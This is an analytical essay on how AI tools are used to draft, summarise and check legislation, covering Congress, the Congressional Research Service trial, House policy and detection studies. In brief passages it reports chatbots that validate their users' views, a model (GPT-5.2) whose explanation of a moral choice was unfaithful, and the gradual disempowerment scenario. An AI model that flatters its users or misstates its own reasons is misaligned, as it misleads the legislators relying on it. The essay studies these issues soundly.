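Some legislators have been more open about using AI. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who advised colleagues in 2025 to read things before voting on them, had ChatGPT write a resolution about AI in January 2023 and said so when he introduced it. The resolution expressed an opinion and would not have changed any law, so a mistake in it would have done little harm.

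In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a much larger plan. Its cabinet approved a new office that would use AI to help write laws, suggest changes to existing ones and track their effects, and the government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. That forecast depends on writing being the slow part of lawmaking, and often it isn't. Faster drafting would not have helped Britain's Childcare Bill of 2015, which stalled for months because ministers hadn't settled the policy.

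In South Dakota, legislators use AI mainly because they have so little help. About 60 staff do research and drafting for the whole legislature, the fewest of any state, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). Kent Roe, one of 70 state representatives, appraises farmland full-time and relies increasingly on AI to keep up. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator with no full-time staff, told the Washington Post that she uses it for policy research, letters to constituents, speeches and writing legislation, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Without the chatbot, Hulse would have to do this work herself, wait for the shared staff or accept a lobbyist's draft.

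Congressional aides use chatbots too. One Republican aide told the Post that he writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot. Many such amendments follow a standard form, like the riders that begin with "none" and forbid an agency to spend money on something, so they are probably among the easier things for a chatbot to write.

The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, built an AI tool called the "Byrd Bot" and used it to help prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, published on 13 January 2026. The tool searches documents and produces text meant to comply with the Byrd rule, which lets senators strike provisions from a reconciliation bill if they don't belong in the budget. The group hoped to "preempt Democrat challenges" after Republicans lost some of their favourite provisions under the rule in 2025, according to Bloomberg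 Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). Members can also use the tool to test an idea and get suggested changes to the wording, according to Townhall's *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (2026).

Some of the Byrd rule's tests suit a machine well, such as whether a provision touches Social Security. It is harder to predict when the Senate parliamentarian will consider a provision's effect on the budget "merely incidental". One good check of the Byrd Bot would be to give it the provisions she reviewed in 2025 and compare its answers with hers. Jodey Arrington, who chairs the House Budget Committee, said only what Republicans could do "if" the bot identified the likely challenges.

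The Byrd Bot may also make bills harder to follow. Drafters already have an incentive to write policies as numbers to get them through the parliamentarian's review. The bot makes this easier by suggesting one rewording after another, and members see only the last version when they vote.

Companies sell drafting tools as well. FiscalNote markets a system that tracks bills, predicts what will happen to them and helps write new ones. It claims clients in all three branches of the federal government but hasn't said which bodies use this product, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*

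### What reaches the House's lawyers

A congressional office that drafts a bill with AI usually still sends it to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. In *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (Politico, 17 August 2026), Owen Dahlkamp reported that the office's lawyers were struggling with a large number of AI-written proposals, many full of errors. He interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. According to The Next Web, four congressional staff involved in drafting told him that using AI was becoming routine in the House.

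His sources described three typical errors in AI drafts: confusing one kind of tax benefit with another, defining "State" too narrowly and citing the wrong statute. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, called incorrect citations "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system".

The false citations are probably the least dangerous of the three errors, because a lawyer who looks one up will see that it is wrong. A tax deduction drafted in place of a credit is still valid law, so the lawyer can find that mistake only by asking what the member wanted. People make all three errors too. TaxProf Blog points out that the differences between kinds of tax benefit confused congressional staff long before they had chatbots.

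The article's most widely repeated claim is that the office spends longer repairing an AI draft than it would spend writing the bill from scratch. This is believable because an AI draft has already filled the gaps that a drafter would ask about in an outline. The drafter has to work out which choices the staff made and which the software made, and even the staff may not know. One person involved told Politico that staff who draft with AI no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply", according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*.

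But the claim is only the impression of one anonymous person who has advised congressional staff on the technology. The lawyers may also notice mainly the bad AI drafts. A staff member told Politico that people who use AI tend not to mention it because it still feels taboo. If an aide carefully checks and corrects an AI draft, the lawyer who receives it may think the aide wrote it.

Warren Burke, who heads the office, told a House subcommittee in March that "in the near term, we are bracing for AI to expand our workload". He added that text from outside the office often takes much longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it. So the problem existed when lobbyists and law firms wrote most outside drafts, and AI lets many more people write them.

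Politico also reported that no bill voted on by either chamber had turned out to be entirely AI-written. A bill could still contain a good deal of AI-written text, and its sponsor wouldn't have to say so. However, the errors people have described so far were in drafts, and somebody caught them.

Charlotte Lee, who works for the government software company Granicus, complained to Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI while the lawyers who check their work can't use commercial AI tools. That may be changing, since Burke testified that some of his staff were evaluating Copilot, with the House's permission, for tasks such as legal research.

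### How much the office's workload grew

Many accounts of the flood cite a 72 per cent increase in requests to the office. The figure comes from Burke's April 2025 testimony and covers only the first 60 days of the Congress that began that January, compared with the same days two years earlier. Burke did not say that AI caused the increase. Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying* repeats the figure as if it described all of 2025.

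The Next Web reports that Burke, in his March 2026 testimony, gave figures for the first 13 months of each Congress. Subtracting the figures for the first 60 days gives the number of requests after that period, as long as the office counted requests the same way in both sets of figures.

| Requests received | Congress of 2023–24 | Congress of 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | up 72% |
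| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | down 6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | up 5.7% |

So the office received fewer requests after the first 60 days than in the same period two years earlier. Members seem to have sent many of their requests sooner, perhaps because Republicans had just won control of both chambers and the presidency and wanted to start quickly.

The longer trend isn't evidence that AI has increased the number of bills either. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the House in 2015 and 2016 and 9,709 in 2021 and 2022, an increase of 49 per cent. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of 2022. In the next two years, when staff could use it, the number rose by another 9 per cent.

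Politico's sources could still be right. The 13 months ended about half a year before the article appeared, and AI use may have grown a lot in between. The number of requests is also a poor measure of the lawyers' workload. If an office that used to send half a page of bullet points now sends 40 pages of AI-written text, that still counts as one request, but a lawyer has to read all 40 pages.

### Summaries of bills and amendments

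Far more members read summaries than read bills, so an AI-written summary may influence more votes than an AI-written clause. In June 2026 Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed one of hundreds of amendments to the annual defence bill, and her office sent the Rules Committee a summary of it. A staff member had copied the summary from a chatbot, and its first line still contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded".

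"Not a shocker," Luna wrote when people noticed. "Most staff use it." She said AI had not written the amendment and that she had told her staff to double-check their work. She was right that the summary broke no House rule. The line that embarrassed her was harmless, since nobody could mistake it for a description of the amendment. A neatly formatted summary that got the amendment wrong would have been worse, and much harder to notice among hundreds of others.

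Some staff have built their own tools for reading bills. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) describes a program that Zachary Florman, the communications director for a California Democrat, built with AI because he can't code. It watches the House's websites for bills coming to the floor, summarises each one and gives arguments for and against it, with page numbers so that users can check them. It also flags self-executing rules, which let leaders change a bill without a separate vote and are easy to miss. The office of Keith Self, a Texas Republican, has built a tool that summarises newly introduced bills, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*.

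Page numbers in a summary let an aide check a surprising claim in a minute, but they don't help the aide notice what the summary leaves out.

Members also ask chatbots questions directly. Mike Flood, who voted for the contempt clause in 2025 without knowing about it, told the Post that while working on a housing bill he asked one where private equity firms were buying up family homes. Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama senator, talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives. "You don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct," he said. "But they put you on the right path."

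### The research service's trial

The Congressional Research Service, which writes the official summaries of bills, has a backlog of thousands of bills without summaries and has tested whether AI could write them. In March 2024 Robert Newlen, then its interim director, told a House subcommittee that it was developing five models and hoped to use them "soon", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). That July the Committee on House Administration (2024) encouraged the service's parent agency, the Library of Congress, to make this work a priority, but noted that the quality of many of the Library's AI experiments still fell short.

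Karen Donfried, the service's current director, gave the results to the same committee on 25 June 2026. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) reports that the service tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that less than 3 per cent of the results met its standards. The service judged the summaries on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. The models produced 3,000 summaries, according to the legislative news service Legis1, so fewer than 90 met the standards.

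This is a bad result, but some of the 97 per cent of summaries that failed may have been accurate, because a summary could also fail for being muddled or dwelling on the wrong provisions. If a summary had to meet all four standards and had an independent 40 per cent chance of meeting each one, about 2.6 per cent of summaries would pass (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Models with that record would still be of little use to the service, though they would not be wrong nearly every time.

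The figure also combines results from six models over two years of testing. AI models improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, but the figure can't show whether the latest ones did better than the earliest. Donfried also didn't say how many summaries by the service's own analysts would have passed under the same marking if the markers didn't know who wrote them.

Members at the hearing were surprised. Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, said the result showed that policymakers "can't have a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy. Greg Murphy of North Carolina said he had asked an AI tool whether AI should replace the research service and got the answer "probably not".

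Donfried has since lowered her aims. "Maybe AI can't help us produce a bill summary out of the gate," she said, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. The service has divided summary writing into steps and is looking for those that AI can do, such as identifying bills about to reach the floor so that analysts can summarise them first. It also planned to spend all of fiscal 2027 comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot.

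She was asking for money at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reports that the service wanted another $1.6 million a year for better models and five specialists, and that the Library had asked for $5.4 million for a system on which it could develop its own models. With its own system, the service could train a model on legislative data and give it confidential material.

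Newlen, by then the acting Librarian of Congress, said that the research service couldn't tolerate a single invented fact or bad citation. Aubrey Wilson, of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, which trains congressional staff to use AI, thinks this standard is the problem. In her *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, she replied that no AI system could meet "100 percent accuracy or nothing", and that an expensive system would sit unused while the service waited for one that could.

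She and Newlen are each right about different bills. Most bills in the backlog will never reach the floor. Without an AI summary, these would usually have no summary at all, so an imperfect but clearly labeled one would probably be useful if it was much better than most of those in the trial. When a bill is about to come to a vote, an error could mislead hundreds of members at once, and the service already has analysts writing those summaries. The service also works for both parties, and members trust it partly because it is seldom wrong. It could lose that trust over a few bad summaries of unimportant bills.

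### A tool that shows what a bill changes

The House has had more success with a narrower tool, the Comparative Print Suite, which it has had since 2022. The suite uses natural language processing (computer methods for analysing text) to show how a bill would change the wording of existing law. Burke's lawyers already prepare such comparisons for committee reports. With the software, staff can get a comparison before there is a report, or for a bill that never gets a report.

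It would have helped with the 2025 food-aid cut, because a reader would have seen the new percentage in a sentence about the states' administrative costs. The reader would still have had to work out the effect on the states.

If the Comparative Print Suite can't place a change with confidence, it returns an error. "There's no hallucinations," Hershowitz told Politico. A chatbot may instead produce something plausible. The error is also useful to the drafter, because it may mean that the bill cites a section that doesn't exist or calls for striking words that aren't there.

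The comparison tool can't detect that a change is missing. For the 2017 mistake over building improvements, even a perfect comparison would have shown the tax code's list of 15-year property unchanged.

### What Congress allows

Each chamber decides which AI tools its staff may use for official work. According to Roll Call, POPVOX Foundation's review of internal policies describes the House's approvals as conditional.

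| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Approved | Approved |
| ChatGPT | Approved | Approved |
| Google Gemini | Approved | Approved |
| Claude | Approved | Not approved |

In April 2026 the Senate's security staff were assessing about 40 more tools. Wilson told the House subcommittee that approval there can take over a year and that some applicants never get a formal answer.

The House has become more permissive about using AI in legislative drafting. Its early guidance said that offices "must not share" draft legislation with AI tools, because a tool might later reveal parts of it to the public, according to Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation's *Unleashing Efficiency*. The Committee on House Administration (2024) approved a full AI policy for the House between July and September 2024. The House's rules for 2025 and 2026 call for more "AI-driven tools"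 for purposes including "efficient legislative drafting", as quoted in POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*. But *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template that offices can adopt, still forbids staff to enter unpublished draft legislation into AI tools.

In the summer of 2025 the House bought 6,000 Copilot licences, and offices could sign up for them from January 2026. By August about half were in use. If each of those had a different user, about a third of House staff were using Copilot, based on the 2023 headcount of 9,247. The share using any AI may well be higher, because staff can also use other approved tools or their own accounts. The House's version of Copilot won't generate criticism of parties or politicians, which gives staff doing political work a reason to use other tools.

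House guidance forbids staff to put constituents' information into a chatbot, make deepfakes, or use AI for personnel decisions or "finalizing legislation". The last ban means that AI may help write a bill but a person must finish it. This is sensible but very easy to satisfy. An aide can ask AI for a bill, glance at the result and forward it to the House's lawyers without breaking the rule. The rule therefore depends on those lawyers questioning the draft, and it works badly if the office asks them only to format it.

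Staff who break the rules can in theory lose access to AI tools, lose their jobs, or face fines or prison. The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen members and staff, and nobody it asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining anyone. A spokesperson for the House's chief administrative officer said the office couldn't comment on possible enforcement. Most staff said they didn't know the rules. "We just had a free-for-all," said a former senior Republican aide whose office paid for both ChatGPT and Claude.

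Enforcement is difficult because each member runs a separate office. In *Can Congress Use AI?*, an interview with Tews (2026), Wilson says some members have banned AI completely while others have adopted it enthusiastically. The administrative officer isn't allowed to disclose which offices use ChatGPT, according to the Washington Examiner. A House office is supposed to have a written AI policy before it gets Copilot, but nobody has published a count of how many have one.

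Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has set stricter rules for her office than Congress has. Her staff may use AI to speed up their work but not to produce final products such as speeches. They have to take training, and the office makes unannounced checks. A member who can dismiss an aide has a better chance of enforcing such a rule than an administrator who isn't supposed to interfere. She would still find it hard to tell whether an aide had read a bill or only an AI summary of it.

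These are internal rules about how staff use software. Transformer reports that no regulation requires a human to draft the text of a law. A sponsor also doesn't have to tell colleagues that AI wrote part of a bill, so a member of Congress could do what Rosário did in Porto Alegre, with or without disclosing it.

Much of the House's guidance is unpublished, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge. Australia's lower house is more open. The department that provides its clerks and committee staff describes how it uses AI in its *AI transparency statement* (Australian Department of the House of Representatives, 2026), which it publishes under a policy that covers the national government.

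The next rules will probably have to cover AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps without a new instruction for each one. No parliament has formally approved them for internal use, according to the newsletter Keeping Pace, but lobbyists and advocacy groups already use them to follow bills and contact Congress.

### Attempts to measure AI use

People who use AI don't always admit it, so some researchers have looked for signs of it in the text. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record and the text of every bill introduced since January 2023 through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a passage. Pangram classified a quarter of the documents submitted to the Record in the latest three months he examined as AI-generated.

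Most of this text was not legislation. Members can add written remarks to the Record without delivering them, and they often do so to congratulate a constituent or mark an anniversary. Pangram classified 26 per cent of those remarks as largely AI-written, compared with only 3 per cent of floor speeches. Aides who use AI to write such remarks do not necessarily use it to draft bills.

The low figure for speeches is also the less certain one. Decker says that Pangram makes a point of having no false positives (human texts wrongly attributed to AI), but one of his readers doubted that this was possible. If Pangram wrongly flagged one human text in 100, false positives would make up about a third of the flagged speeches but only about 3 per cent of the flagged written remarks.

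Bills are harder to test for AI-written text than speeches. The House's lawyers rewrite much of what they receive, so a bill that began with a chatbot may show no sign of it by the time a member introduces it. Statutory language is also repetitive and formulaic, and a detection program trained mainly on ordinary prose may misjudge it. A low score for a bill would therefore be weak evidence of how its sponsor's office produced the first draft.

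Decker also looked for effects on policy by having Claude rate how liberal or conservative each text was, and he checked the ratings against an established measure of members' ideology. Within both parties, AI-written remarks were rated more socially progressive than other remarks, by about 30 per cent of the gap between the parties. He found a smaller difference in bills, but it seemed to come from resolutions rather than proposals that would change the law. He thinks the ratings mostly reflected the writing style of AI companies' products. That explanation is more likely because he used one AI model to judge text that other models may have written.

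Decker found no sign that AI users introduced more bills once he allowed for how productive they had been before. A commenter from POPVOX Foundation objected that the number of bills misses other possible effects, such as better oversight or worse drafting. Decker also withdrew his finding that aides carried their AI habits with them when they changed offices, which came from a test inspired by the work of Kao and Ji. He had failed to remove the general rise in AI use over time, and the effect disappeared when he corrected this. His study is an unpublished first attempt, and the makers of Pangram let him use their tool free for much of the work.

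Spending records are another possible measure of AI use. POPVOX searched the Senate's published accounts for payments to AI companies and found none to OpenAI, Anthropic or several others. It warned that senators' offices might still be using AI. The Senate approved ChatGPT for official work, and a payment may appear under another company's name or as part of a larger contract. If an aide pays for a personal account, the payment won't appear in the Senate's accounts.

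For now, the best evidence comes from asking the people involved. Their answers show that AI use is common among congressional staff, but not how many clauses AI has written. Hulse listens for AI-written speeches in the South Dakota Senate. She told the Post that "your ears will start to pick up" when a colleague is reading one out.

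## Whether AI drafting widens the old gap or makes a new one

The effect of AI drafting on members depends on what happens to the people they used to ask about bills, however many clauses AI has written so far. Legislatures could pass bills that few members had read, because drafters, aides and committee staff had read them and did six useful things.

| What these people do | Effect of AI drafting | Evidence so far |
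|---|---|---|
| Ask the question that exposes an undecided point | Weakens it, unless someone tells the software to ask | Accounts from people who work with House drafters |
| Fit the text to existing law | Weakens it now, may later replace much of it | Reports of wrong citations, and one reliable comparison tool |
| Remember why a clause is there | Weakens it | Experiments on how models explain their answers |
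| Answer questions, and lose their jobs if they do it badly | Replaces the answers but not the penalty | The same experiments, and argument |
| Warn others about a clause | Could replace part of it | A few tools that staff have built |
| Train their successors | Probably weakens it | Opinion only |

An office that goes straight from an idea to a chatbot's bill skips the close questioning that Ward Hussey used to give staff about their tax proposals. TaxProf Blog suggests that this may be "the endpoint of a long process of deskilling" in Congress. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative who uses AI regularly, told Transformer that chatbots tend to validate their users' opinions, which is a weakness in a drafting tool. An office could tell the chatbot to question it first, and TaxProf Blog thinks legislators might recover some lost expertise this way. But legislators would have to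 want that questioning, while Hussey questioned staff whether they wanted it or not.

Software is most likely to take over the work of fitting text to existing law, because other people can check the result. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), data scientist Nathan Sanders and computer security expert Bruce Schneier give the example of an insurance bill that repeats a list of disasters but leaves one out in one place. AI could easily catch that omission.

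The penalty for bad advice is harder to replace. A legislator can judge a human adviser by his record and party ties, and the adviser has a reputation to lose. Lucau and Voicu point out in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) that neither protection works on an AI model. A legislator can switch to another company's product, but that is a much weaker threat than dismissing an aide.

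Priestley also worries about replacing entry-level lawyers, which she calls "very cannibalistic". Junior drafters presumably learn on the routine bills that AI would take over first, and the House's drafting office already has too few experienced lawyers to teach them.

### The case that only the author changes

Sanders and Schneier accept that AI-written law has real risks, but say these are "not dramatically different from what we endure today". People also write laws that fail, and lobbyists already influence the text for their clients. They cite research showing that the state legislatures with the fewest resources copied the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), they argue that AI can offer legislators with few resources help "with fewer strings attached".

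Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Transformer that "a lot of legislation is written by 20 year old interns" and that AI might be better than some of them. More senior staff check the interns' drafts, and members can still change them.

AI drafting doesn't change who is answerable for a law either. In 2023 Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT to help write a bill regulating AI. The bill said that people should attribute any errors to "its human authors". According to The Next Web, Norma Torres, a member of the Committee on House Administration, said in August 2026 that responsibility for a bill "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot".

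Rabanos and Spaić (2026) argue in *The Death of the Legal Author* that law doesn't need an intention behind its words. Some legal philosophers would object that a text nobody meant can't be law. Rabanos and Spaić test this objection on the Porto Alegre ordinance, which ChatGPT wrote from a 49-word prompt. The councillor who typed the prompt intended to make law and to achieve some result, but nobody had an intention behind the particular words, because in their view ChatGPT has no intentions.

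They are probably right, since the council voted for the ordinance and people have to obey it. A judge would have no drafter to ask what a word meant, but courts can interpret a law without one, as the Supreme Court did in *King v. Burwell*. A council member, though, needs to know what the word means before voting.

The argument from precedent is strongest for the members who vote, because most of them would not have read the bill whoever wrote it, and weaker for everyone else. A lobbyist who writes a clause knows what it is for, and a member can ask him about it or ask who is paying him. If a chatbot fills a gap in the draft that its user never noticed, there may be no one who can explain the clause.

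Sanders and Schneier also predict that AI, which makes detailed provisions easier to write, will make laws more detailed. They cite a study of laws enacted between 1993 and 2014, which found that significant laws were 65 per cent more complex under divided government than similar laws under unified government. Legislators who distrust a president want to leave his agencies less discretion. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave Congress another reason to be specific when it overturned the Chevron doctrine, which had given agencies broad power to fill in the details of laws.

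If Congress wrote 50 pages of rules that an agency would otherwise have written, members would have 50 more pages to vote on. The public could also lose a chance to object. Agencies must consider public comments when they make rules, but Congress has no such duty and can waive its own waiting periods.

### The case that something new is lost

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to do the work, which gives people influence that nobody planned. States that live on oil revenue, for instance, depend less on taxes from their citizens, so they can listen to them less.

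If AI does the work instead, people lose the second kind of influence, and the first kind becomes harder to use because workers and taxpayers have less to bargain with. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence governments and public opinion, so the loss spreads from one system to another. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose control for good, even if no AI system ever tried to seize it.

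Politicians might still formally make the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. People can question a human official, but a review of an AI system's decisions might itself depend on more AI.

The argument fits Congress quite well. A leader who wants a 1,000-page bill today needs many people to write it. Those people know the text partly because they worked on it, and other members benefit from their knowledge. Cross and Gluck add that Congress divides drafting, cost estimates and procedural advice among nonpartisan offices, which stops any one party or leader from controlling the whole process. With AI, a leader's own aides could produce a long bill without most of these people. The aides would still need an official cost estimate, and for a reconciliation bill they would need to satisfy the Senate parliamentarian, so some people outside the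 leader's office would still read it.

This is a forecast supported mostly by analogies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. This objection matters less for drafting than for the whole economy, because AI can already write bills, though often badly.

A better reason for doubt is that legislatures set their own rules. Congress has no competitor to lose business to if its lawyers take an extra week over a bill, so it isn't forced to replace them as a company might be. But parties compete within Congress, and a new majority that can write its programme in days has a reason not to wait for the drafting office, particularly if it expects to lose its majority at the next election.

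### The case that AI can repair the gap

Sanders and Schneier also think AI could help members understand bills. An aide could ask an AI tool how a bill would affect the member's district, or which provisions conflict with her views. They suggest one such tool might help an office as much as several extra staff, at far lower cost. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) similarly argues that models can help with policymaking generally, because they can search more text than a team could read and give people comparisons to check.

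An AI tool could have helped Marjorie Taylor Greene in May 2025. If her aides had asked it to list everything in the bill that took powers away from the states, it would probably have found the clause on state AI laws. The Congressional Research Service's poor results with AI summaries don't rule this out, since searching for one kind of clause is easier than writing a balanced summary. Her aides could have checked the clauses the tool found by reading them, but that wouldn't have revealed any it missed.

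AI would also help offices that get little help now. Hall and Deardorff's model predicts that lobbyists will favour productive, influential offices, but a junior member can buy the same chatbot as a committee chair. Priestley, whose state gives legislators no offices or paid staff, uses AI to summarise long bills in a few sentences for colleagues whose support she wants.

However, the same tools could help people hide clauses. In 2023 Sanders and Schneier warned that lobbyists could use AI to write "microlegislation", small, hard-to-detect changes to must-pass bills that are valuable to a client (reported in The Washington Times, 2023). Two years later they noted that legislative AI tools could find loopholes or create them. Someone hiding clauses benefits if even one survives, and reviewers have to search the whole bill to find it, but many people can search at once and any of them could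 expose it.

Schneier and Sanders developed their views in a book, also called *Rewiring Democracy*, which they tell readers they wrote without AI. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), a review of the book, calls this "a revealing disclaimer". They can recommend AI for one job and not use it for another without contradicting themselves, but they evidently expected readers to care whether a person had chosen the words.

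### A hypothetical bill, written three ways

In an example with invented numbers, a bill has 1,000 pages and 2,000 clauses. The aides' instructions settle what 1,200 of the clauses should do and leave something undecided in the other 800.

Suppose first that legislative counsel draft the bill. They ask the aides about all 800 open points, and the aides decide each one and read the finished draft. For every clause, a lawyer can then explain the wording and an aide can explain the purpose.

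Now suppose that AI drafts the bill from the same instructions and fills all 800 gaps. Counsel read every clause, notice 500 of the filled gaps and ask the aides what they want. Nobody asks about the other 300 because they look finished, so the bill contains clauses whose effects nobody chose, even though a lawyer can say what those effects are.

Finally, suppose that AI drafts the bill and writes the summary, while counsel only format the bill. An aide reads 200 clauses, all of which she had requested. She knows what she wanted from another 1,000 but hasn't checked whether the text does it.

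| | Counsel draft | AI drafts, counsel review | AI drafts and summarises, counsel format |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have read a typical clause | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clauses nobody has read for meaning | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Clauses whose wording and purpose people can explain | 2,000 | 1,700 | 200 |

In each case, the member voting on the bill may not have read any of it. If counsel drafted it, she can get an answer about any clause with two telephone calls. If counsel only reviewed an AI draft, the old gap is wider, because fewer people know the bill and nobody can tell her the reason for 300 of its clauses. If counsel only formatted the draft, there is a new gap, because there may be nobody she can ask about most of the clauses.

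Even with the third bill, budget analysts would in practice study the clauses that cost money, and opponents would look for clauses to attack. A bill like that seems unlikely for now, but a short AI draft could end up in a must-pass package with no work beyond formatting.

The difference between the first two arrangements depends on how many filled gaps the lawyers notice. If they notice all 800, an AI draft leaves the members no worse off. Researchers could measure this by giving drafters AI-written bills along with the original instructions and counting the unrequested choices the drafters find.

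### Comparing AI with real people

The example makes human drafters look better than they often are. Experts left a line out of the 2017 tax law, and lobbyists and aides have served their own interests. AI drafting could therefore be worse than ideal human drafting and still be better than much of what Congress gets now.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer he would test this by having trained people and AI models look for errors in the same draft laws, then comparing what they found. Besides accuracy, human and AI drafting differ in how easily opponents can find problems. If a person slips in a clause for his own ends, his motive gives opponents a clue about what to look for, but they have less idea where to look when AI fills a gap by accident, because nobody has a motive.

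### Whether a model's explanation is a real reason

Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who runs an AI consultancy, told Transformer that people can't hold AI to account because it can't explain why it chose its words. In one sense a chatbot explains too easily, since it will give reasons for any clause, even one someone else wrote.

Lucau and Voicu asked six models to write the most likely official justification for each of 15 changes to Romanian law, then had another AI model rate the results against the real ones on a scale of 1 to 5. The best three models averaged more than 4.6. All the models did well on standard laws, such as those that implement European Union directives, and worse on unusual political proposals. The lowest average score was 3.93, for a proposal to reserve money for a particular religious institution. For proposals like this, the models gave plausible reasons that had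 no basis in the official document.

The study is small. Its AI judge never gave a score below 3 and tended to give longer answers higher scores. An official justification may also leave out the real political reason for a law. Still, the study shows that a model can write a convincing account of why a law exists without information about how it came about.

A model might know more about a clause that it wrote itself. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that it probably doesn't, because language models lack access to the internal processes that produce their answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report a more encouraging experiment. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, first without the explanation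 and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provided:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent provides 8 of a possible 30 points, or 27 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to their own reasons.

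But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every model that used them. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, and its explanation was that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men.

So a model's explanation is partly a report of its reasons and partly a reconstruction, and a member can't tell how much of each she is getting. In the experiment, the models made simple choices between two answers and explained each choice at the time. But a member who asks about a clause a month later may be using a new conversation or a newer model with no record of the drafting, in which case she gets only a reconstruction.

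People also invent reasons afterwards, but others who were there can contradict them. An office that uses AI could get some of that protection by keeping its prompts and drafts. These would show what a person had asked for, though the record might be short, as in Porto Alegre, where it would have been 49 words.

### The same mistake in many offices

A second model can check the first, but it may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. When one model marked another's work, it counted the mistakes the two models shared as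 correct.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same forecasting questions. House offices may use chatbots from all three companies. If one office drafts a bill with one company's chatbot and an opponent checks it with another's, both may miss the same mistake.

Copies of a single model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between their errors. At that level, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, because 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) is 1.4. If each AI reader missed 20 per cent of the bad clauses in a bill, two independent readers would both miss 4 per cent, but two with that correlation would both miss about 15 per cent.

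None of these studies used bills, so the figure for legislation could be lower or higher. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that measured similarity depends on which models and questions researchers choose and what they count as independence. People make shared mistakes too, since one leadership summary can mislead every office that relies on it. But a specialist, such as the Senate tax lawyer who found the tax-return clause in 2004, makes different mistakes from a general-purpose model.

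An AI reader is therefore most useful to someone who already has a reason to be suspicious. A tribal government worried about exclusion can have AI check every definition of "State" in a bill, and then read the definitions itself. People who would each lose a few dollars have less reason to look, but AI reduces the work enough that a small advocacy group might do it for them.

These readers still need the final text before the vote. In May 2025, members had eight hours, which would have been enough time to search the whole bill with AI and check the most worrying results, unless the leaders had also used AI to rewrite it at six in the morning.
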